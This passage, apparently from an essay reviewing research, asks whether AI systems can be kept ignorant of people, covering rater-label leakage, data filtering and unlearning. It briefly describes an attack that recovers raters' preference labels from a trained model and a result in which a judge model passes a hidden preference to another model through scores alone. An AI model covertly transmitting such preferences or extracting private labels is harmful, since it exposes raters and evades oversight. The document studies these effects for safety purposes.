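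The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that, once a system has learned about people, known removal methods are unlikely to make that knowledge permanently unusable if it would help with the system's task. Whether developers could withhold the knowledge from the start remains an open question.

### What approval labels reveal about raters

Human feedback can teach a system about people even if all its other data concern physics. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, train a reward model to predict these judgments, and then train the original model to earn high predicted scores. A reward model that predicts approval is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, even if nobody can recover any rater's gender or age from it.

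The labels depend on who gives them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, collecting 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

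The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity score by 3.4 points. A group's judgments can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but this does not mean that the model represents the raters' politics, race or gender.

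A single label reveals very little about the person who gave it. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a 0.55 probability that a woman would see more harm in an image than a man. One such rating would have an AUROC of 0.55 for guessing gender. If ratings were normally distributed and independent, the average of 20 would reach about 0.71. The real figure is probably lower because mistakes are likely to cluster by person, as with tweets.

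Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, tried to predict raters' traits directly. Each rater had judged the toxicity of 20 comments and answered a survey on topics such as their social media use. The best predictions were right 63% of the time for gender and 47% for race, and predictions of some other traits were close to random. These best results used only the survey answers, so they are poor evidence that raters' traits can be predicted from their toxicity labels.

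The same experiments are better evidence of another kind of human model, one that predicts an individual's reactions without being told their race or gender. The most accurate method predicted a person's ratings from the comment alone with an average error of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the rater's demographic traits lowered the error to 0.71, while adding their earlier ratings lowered it more, to 0.66.

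Labels can still reveal something about raters' demographic groups. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes representations of individual raters that are learned from their labels and form clusters with different common demographic features. The researchers regard their method as protecting privacy because it doesn't use these features. But if a feature is more common in one cluster than in another, anyone who knows a rater's cluster can guess it more accurately. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work that inferred people's gender from their ratings, using only a few users whose gender was known.

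*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), however, cites research on four labelling tasks that found no significant differences between genders. Whether such differences appear probably depends largely on the task, since men and women have more reason to disagree about sexist jokes than about spelling.

Once a reward model has combined many people's labels, its scores may reveal more about shared opinions than about any one rater. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of survey respondents and found that each demographic group ranked similarly across the models, so some groups are consistently better represented than others. This pattern may come from the raters or from the text the models learned from before they were trained on ratings.

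An attacker can also try to recover the labels. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that checks how strongly a trained model favours one of two answers, and compares this with a model that never saw the labels. The comparison matters because anyone might guess, without seeing the labels, that raters preferred a polite, correct answer to a rude, wrong one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a language model described the sort of person who would prefer a given answer, and GPT-4o usually judged the descriptions accurate. A similar problem limits this result, which shows that the descriptions fit the answers but not whether they fit the people who chose them.

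Even ratings of meaningless material may carry a rater's preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference for an animal scored another model's lists of invented words or numbers. The other model picked up the preference through the scores alone. Both models started from the same base model in the main experiment, so the result may not apply to human raters.

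### Withholding data instead of removing knowledge

Developers can avoid some of the problems of removal by never giving a model the relevant text. The most detailed early test of this concerned biology that could help someone make weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test a two-stage filter.

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
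2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged to be about dangerous biology.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the main training data. The two-stage filter increased the computation required by less than 1%. Filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably decline.

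The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were much more resistant to this than models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

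Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents to try to keep medicine out of their models but leave the rest of biology in. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored at about chance on two medical exams. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered.

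The effect of filtering grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a related trend for protein models. As training went on, withholding viral proteins made a growing difference to how well the models predicted those proteins, but barely affected how well they predicted others.

Filtered models can still learn something about the missing subject. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games without a check, which is a direct threat to the king that the opponent must answer. When shown positions with a check, these models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

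The models had still not mastered the rule. In a related experiment, the researchers left checks in the games but never trained the model to predict the replies to them. This model gave about half its probability to moves that only the check made illegal, while an ordinary model gave them 2%. It had learned which moves were good from the rest of the data, but not that it had to get its king out of check.

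Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for incomplete filtering. Let $o_1$ be the odds of a correct answer from a model trained on all examples of a skill, and $o_0$ the odds from a model trained on none. If a model trains on a share $f$ of the examples and is equally good at everything else, its odds are

$$o_f = f\,o_1 + (1-f)\,o_0$$

Suppose the fully trained model is right 95% of the time ($o_1=19$) and the untrained one is right a third of the time ($o_0=0.5$). A filter that misses 10% of examples leaves odds of 2.35, or about 70% accuracy, and one that misses only 3% still leaves about 51%. The formula was accurate for this chess skill and for naming capital cities, but much less so for several other skills, where the researchers had to fit an extra adjustment.

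Models can also acquire missing knowledge from relatively little data. Marosi and Antal kept only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust in the training data of one model with 7 billion weights. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the researchers put the documents back, the model quickly made up half of the difference. Getting to that accuracy took it only 2.1% as many tokens as it had taken the unfiltered model. The chess models needed less data to learn the missing skill as they improved at the rest of the game.

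Marosi and Antal report that a more capable model falls further behind an unfiltered one in the withheld skill but needs less data to catch up. This is a problem for anyone who wants a very capable system to remain ignorant of people. It does not contradict the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found, because their attack used only about 0.055% as many tokens as the original training.

Withholding data works better than removing knowledge afterwards. Chess models that had never learned to answer checks needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed. After one kind of removal, the skill largely came back within 12 training steps on data that contained no replies to checks. Withholding data had a smaller advantage, or none, for grammar, where removal had not lowered the skill as far. On the whole, these results support Kumar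 and Garrabrant's view that developers should decide early whether a system will model people.

Another general weakness of unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model, is that it can damage other knowledge. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about image generators, robustly removing a concept must damage others whose representations overlap with it. None of the 13 methods they tested both removed a concept thoroughly and left neighbouring concepts intact. Knowledge of people probably overlaps with much else, including knowledge of language, history and medicine.

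### Systems trained only on science and mathematics

Filtering out biology that is useful for weapons is much easier than filtering out knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Most knowledge of people is not of the first kind. A filter could remove psychology textbooks, but novels, news reports and arguments on internet forums would still teach a model how people react to an insult. None of these filtering experiments tried to withhold knowledge of people as a whole.

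A more radical proposal is to train AI only on subjects such as physics and mathematics. Garrabrant finds it plausible that such a system could be easier to make safe, and that its inventions could help with the remaining problems, perhaps through better brain scanning. Shah agrees that this can work for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold does. He doubts that it would work for scientific reasoning in general, because learning from people how to reason is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

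Scientific texts also contain information about people, because researchers try to persuade reviewers that a question matters and textbooks warn students about common mistakes. Small fragments may be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations in them. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, much of what a model learned about a withheld skill came from related positions. Developers who wanted to withhold knowledge of people would have to remove such related material too, and it is hard to say how much that would include.

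Filtering this much would remove a lot of useful training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) points out that filtering removes data when larger models need ever more of it. It also reports that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy text. Such models therefore lose more when text is discarded, and they may also learn more from any traces of human behaviour that remain.

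Kumar and Garrabrant suggest using automatically generated virtual worlds, which would avoid human text and video altogether. The people who write the generating program would still leave some traces in it, but far fewer than a library of scientific papers contains. Feedback could come from a simulation or a proof checker instead of human raters. Developers would still have to state useful tasks without referring to what people want, which the essay concedes is difficult.

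Such a system could also learn about people from what it reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage about dangerous biology along with each question, and the models answered well even though they had not been trained on the subject. A physics system that reads its users' e-mails would likewise get information about people from them. Its developers would have to control what it reads in use as well as its training data.
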